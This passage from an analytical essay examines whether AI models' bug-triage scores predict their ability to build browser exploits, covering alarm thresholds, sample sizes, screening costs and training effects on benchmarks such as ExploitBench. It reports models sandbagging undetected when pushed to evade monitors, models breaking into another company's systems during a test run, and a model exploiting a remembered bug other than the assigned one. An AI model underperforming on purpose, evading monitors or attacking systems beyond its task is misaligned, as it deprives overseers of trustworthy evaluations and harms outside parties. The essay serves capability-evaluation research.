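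The set-up also affected which models were flagged. With prompts to continue, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 23 triggered bugs to 11, partly because of technical failures, and Kimi K2.6 rose from 16 to 21. The 20-bug rule again flagged five models but not the same five, so an evaluator who reported only the number of alarms would have missed the change.

A higher cut-off would have avoided the false alarms but given no early warning. Any cut-off from 28 to 37 triggered bugs would have flagged only Mythos Preview, which could already build exploits. Someone would also have had to choose that cut-off after seeing the results.

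### False alarms that come true later

The alarm for GPT-5.5 was false in the main experiment, since the model never achieved code execution there, but it was also what an early warning should look like. By early September, OpenAI had published results showing that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved code execution in some attempts on newer V8 bugs. An evaluator who had asked in May whether OpenAI would have a model that could do this within four months would count the alarm as correct.

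Almost any alarm eventually comes true because models keep improving, so the evaluator has to fix the time period before looking at the outcome. The evaluator also has to define "successor". The alarm for Sonnet 4.6 looks correct if any later Anthropic model counts as a successor, but not necessarily if only later Sonnet models do.

A longer horizon can also reveal misses. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 triggered 13 bugs, so none of the three rules flagged it, with or without the prompts. By the end of October its successor, GLM 5.3, had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox. If the outcome is a full exploit against any major browser within six months, all three rules missed one of the most important cases of the year, since GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model. This would not count as a miss if the exploit had to involve V8, because similar attacks on Chrome failed.

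To test a rule fairly, evaluators would have to settle all of this in advance. For example, they might predict that if a developer's best model triggers at least 20 of these 41 bugs under a stated set-up, then within six months that developer will have a model that achieves code execution on at least five of 20 newer V8 bugs. Evaluators could score that prediction for every developer, including those whose models fell below the threshold. After a few years they would have a meaningful estimate of precision and recall, provided that the bug sets had not saturated or leaked into training data.

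### Indicators closer to the exploit

A model's first primitives are the most obvious alternative to triage scores. They come later than diagnosis, so they leave less time to respond, but they show progress through the stage where most models were stuck. In the main experiment GPT-5.5 built primitives outside the sandbox on two bugs, and with prompts Opus 4.7 built them on one. Later models from both companies built more exploits. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from only two developers, and both were improving at nearly everything.

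First successes are also easy to miss because they are rare. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved code execution in 0.8% of Anthropic's Firefox trials shortly before Mythos Preview reached 72.4%. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, which tests attacks on the kinds of software that the company uses to contain its models, Sol solved one of 22 challenges and Astra ten. In both cases a single-digit success rate preceded a large jump. (Both cases are also memorable because a jump followed. Nobody keeps a list of the rare successes that led nowhere for a year.)

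If each attempt had an independent 0.8% chance of success, an evaluator would need 373 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. ExploitBench's 41 bugs with three runs each give 123 attempts, which would produce at least one success only about 63% of the time. This calculation is rough because real attempts vary in difficulty, but a test with a few dozen attempts can easily miss the first signs of the ability.

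Repeated runs help more once a model has a moderate chance of success. Lee and Brumley found that on bugs where Mythos Preview achieved code execution at least once, the median was two successful runs out of three. At that rate, a single run would fail a third of the time, and three independent runs would all fail about 4% of the time.

Conditional success rates show which stage is improving, but they are unstable when few runs reach the earlier stage. Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives inside the sandbox on 70% of the bugs it triggered, compared with 48% for GPT-5.5, yet only GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox. Gemini got outside in none of 16 cases, but even with a true success rate of 10%, it would have had no successes about 19% of the time.

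Evaluators can also give the model the diagnosis and test only whether it can build the exploit. Consider a hypothetical model that diagnoses 20% of bugs and can exploit half of those it has diagnosed. Working alone, it exploits 10% of bugs. With the diagnosis supplied, it might exploit as many as 50%, which would show that poor diagnosis was its main limitation. A second model that diagnoses 95% of bugs but exploits only 1% of those would score close to zero on both exploitation tests and would be far from dangerous despite its excellent triage score.

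A rising triage score would be a serious warning for the first model but would hardly matter for the second. Triage scores are therefore much more informative alongside an assisted exploit test than alone. ExploitBench, which supplies the patch, and ExploitGym, which supplies a PoC, already provide much of what such a test needs.

An assisted test does not always give advance notice, though, because attackers can often get the diagnosis elsewhere, as GLM 5.3 did from Mozilla's published fixes. A model that can build exploits only when given a patch already endangers everyone who has not installed the update.

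Direct exploit tests measure the ability to build exploits, so no one has to show that their scores predict it, but the scores can still mislead. OpenAI suspects that knowledge of old vulnerabilities inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which the model achieved even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. On one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned bug, then recalled a different known bug and used it to achieve code execution, so the perfect score does not mean that Astra exploited every assigned bug. The benchmark will need newer bugs for as long as it is in use.

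Direct tests can also miss a capability, since a model may fail because of poor elicitation. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A sensible evaluator would give the agent good tools, prompt it to continue after it gives up, repeat the runs, and still leave a margin below the threshold.

Of these options, the first exploit primitives a model builds for recent bugs with mitigations enabled look like the best early indicator at present. They are close enough to full exploitation to be informative, and a grader can check them without relying on anyone's judgement. Measuring them takes substantial resources and carries some risk, so people keep looking for an earlier indicator.

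### Triage as a cheap screen

The modest case for triage is that it can screen models for exploit testing. Every model takes the triage test, and the evaluator stops testing those that do very poorly. Those that do reasonably well go on to the exploit test, since a good triage result shows only that more testing is necessary.

Screening models by triage score first would save little money. At ExploitBench's prices, running all nine models three times on each bug would cost about $44,500. Skipping the four models that triggered fewer than 20 bugs would save about $1,700, or 4%, because weak models stop early or are cheap to run. The strong models account for nearly all of the cost, and they would pass the screen and take the exploit test anyway.

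Leading developers can probably afford to skip the triage screen and run the full benchmark every week. For a model as expensive as Mythos Preview, that would cost about $650,000 over six months, which is very little for a company that trains such models, though a lot for a university.

Safety is a better reason to keep triage as a screening test. During an ExploitGym run in July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. An evaluator can test triage with a saved crash report and a copy of the source code, without giving the model a live target or instructions to attack one. Outside researchers who lack permission to run exploit tests could run this test too. A clear failure at triage might be enough evidence for now from a small developer whose models are well behind the frontier.

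The strongest objection is that the screen relies on failures, which are the results evaluators can trust least. A model can hardly explain 50 difficult crashes correctly by accident, but it can fail for many reasons besides inability, such as a refusal, a bad prompt, a technical fault, or deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, mostly by instructing it to, the model could sandbag without being detected. These tests do not show that it would do so unprompted, but they weaken any safety argument that relies on a capable model's poor results.

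The objection matters little for the leading models, because they are unlikely to fail the screen. Triage tests are most useful where exploit risk is lowest, which limits how much they can contribute to decisions about the Critical threshold. Weekly testing during training is an exception, because a sudden rise in triage scores could prompt an exploit test months before the planned one.

### Training that breaks the link

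All of this assumes that the relationship between triage scores and skill at exploit building will hold for the next model, but developers could change it without meaning to.

Suppose the developer of the earlier invented model, which diagnoses 80% of bugs and exploits 8%, trains the next version on thousands of crash reports and their fixes, as a company selling tools to defenders might. Diagnosis rises to 95% and exploitation stays at 8%. An alarm based on the old relationship between the two scores would fire, but the developer would find no change when it tested exploitation. After a few such false alarms, the developer might reasonably ignore the alarm, and would then be unprepared when a general improvement in the model raised both scores.

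Defensive training does not always separate the two abilities this way. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to "find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities" for security teams. The surest way to validate that a bug is exploitable is to exploit it, and the model's run on the Linux kernel produced 948 working exploits. Training a model to explain and repair crashes might not affect its ability to build exploits, but training it to confirm which crashes an attacker could exploit probably would. An evaluator would need to know which kind of training a developer used, and developers rarely publish that much detail.

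Training a model to refuse, by contrast, can make the lead time look longer than it is. Suppose the developer now teaches the same model to decline exploit work, so that its exploit score falls from 8% to 1% while its triage score stays at 95%. The exploit score fell because the model is less willing to build exploits, so an attacker who gets round the refusals recovers the 8% immediately. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can retrain it to stop refusing, which requires no further progress in AI.

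OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59% for the older Sol. An outside evaluator with ordinary access could see exploit scores fall from Sol to Astra, even though Astra is much better at building exploits. If Astra still answered requests to explain crashes, triage and exploit scores would move in opposite directions.

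Refusals can keep a model's score below an alarm threshold, as Astra's biology results show. OpenAI had set an indicative threshold of 80% on a set of questions about laboratory work. Astra scored 63.33%, but its score rose to 90%, above the threshold, when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes.

Counting refusals as successes works badly for exploit tests. Default safety filters blocked 88.2% of GPT-5.5's runs in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so even a model with no ability would score at least 88% under the same filters. It is better to test a version of the model that seldom refuses, as OpenAI's framework requires. For ExploitBench, the company reported Astra's results with the access it gives approved defenders. Outside evaluators need the same access, or their exploit scores will reflect the model's safety training more than its ability.

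A developer can also try to remove the ability itself, as Anthropic did experimentally with Opus 4.7. If that worked, a high triage score with a low exploit score would be good news. But an evaluator could not tell this apart from a model that refuses, gives up early or is sandbagging from the two scores alone. Retraining a copy of the model on a modest number of exploit tasks would help show whether the ability was gone. If the copy's exploit score quickly returned to the level its triage score suggested, the ability was still there.
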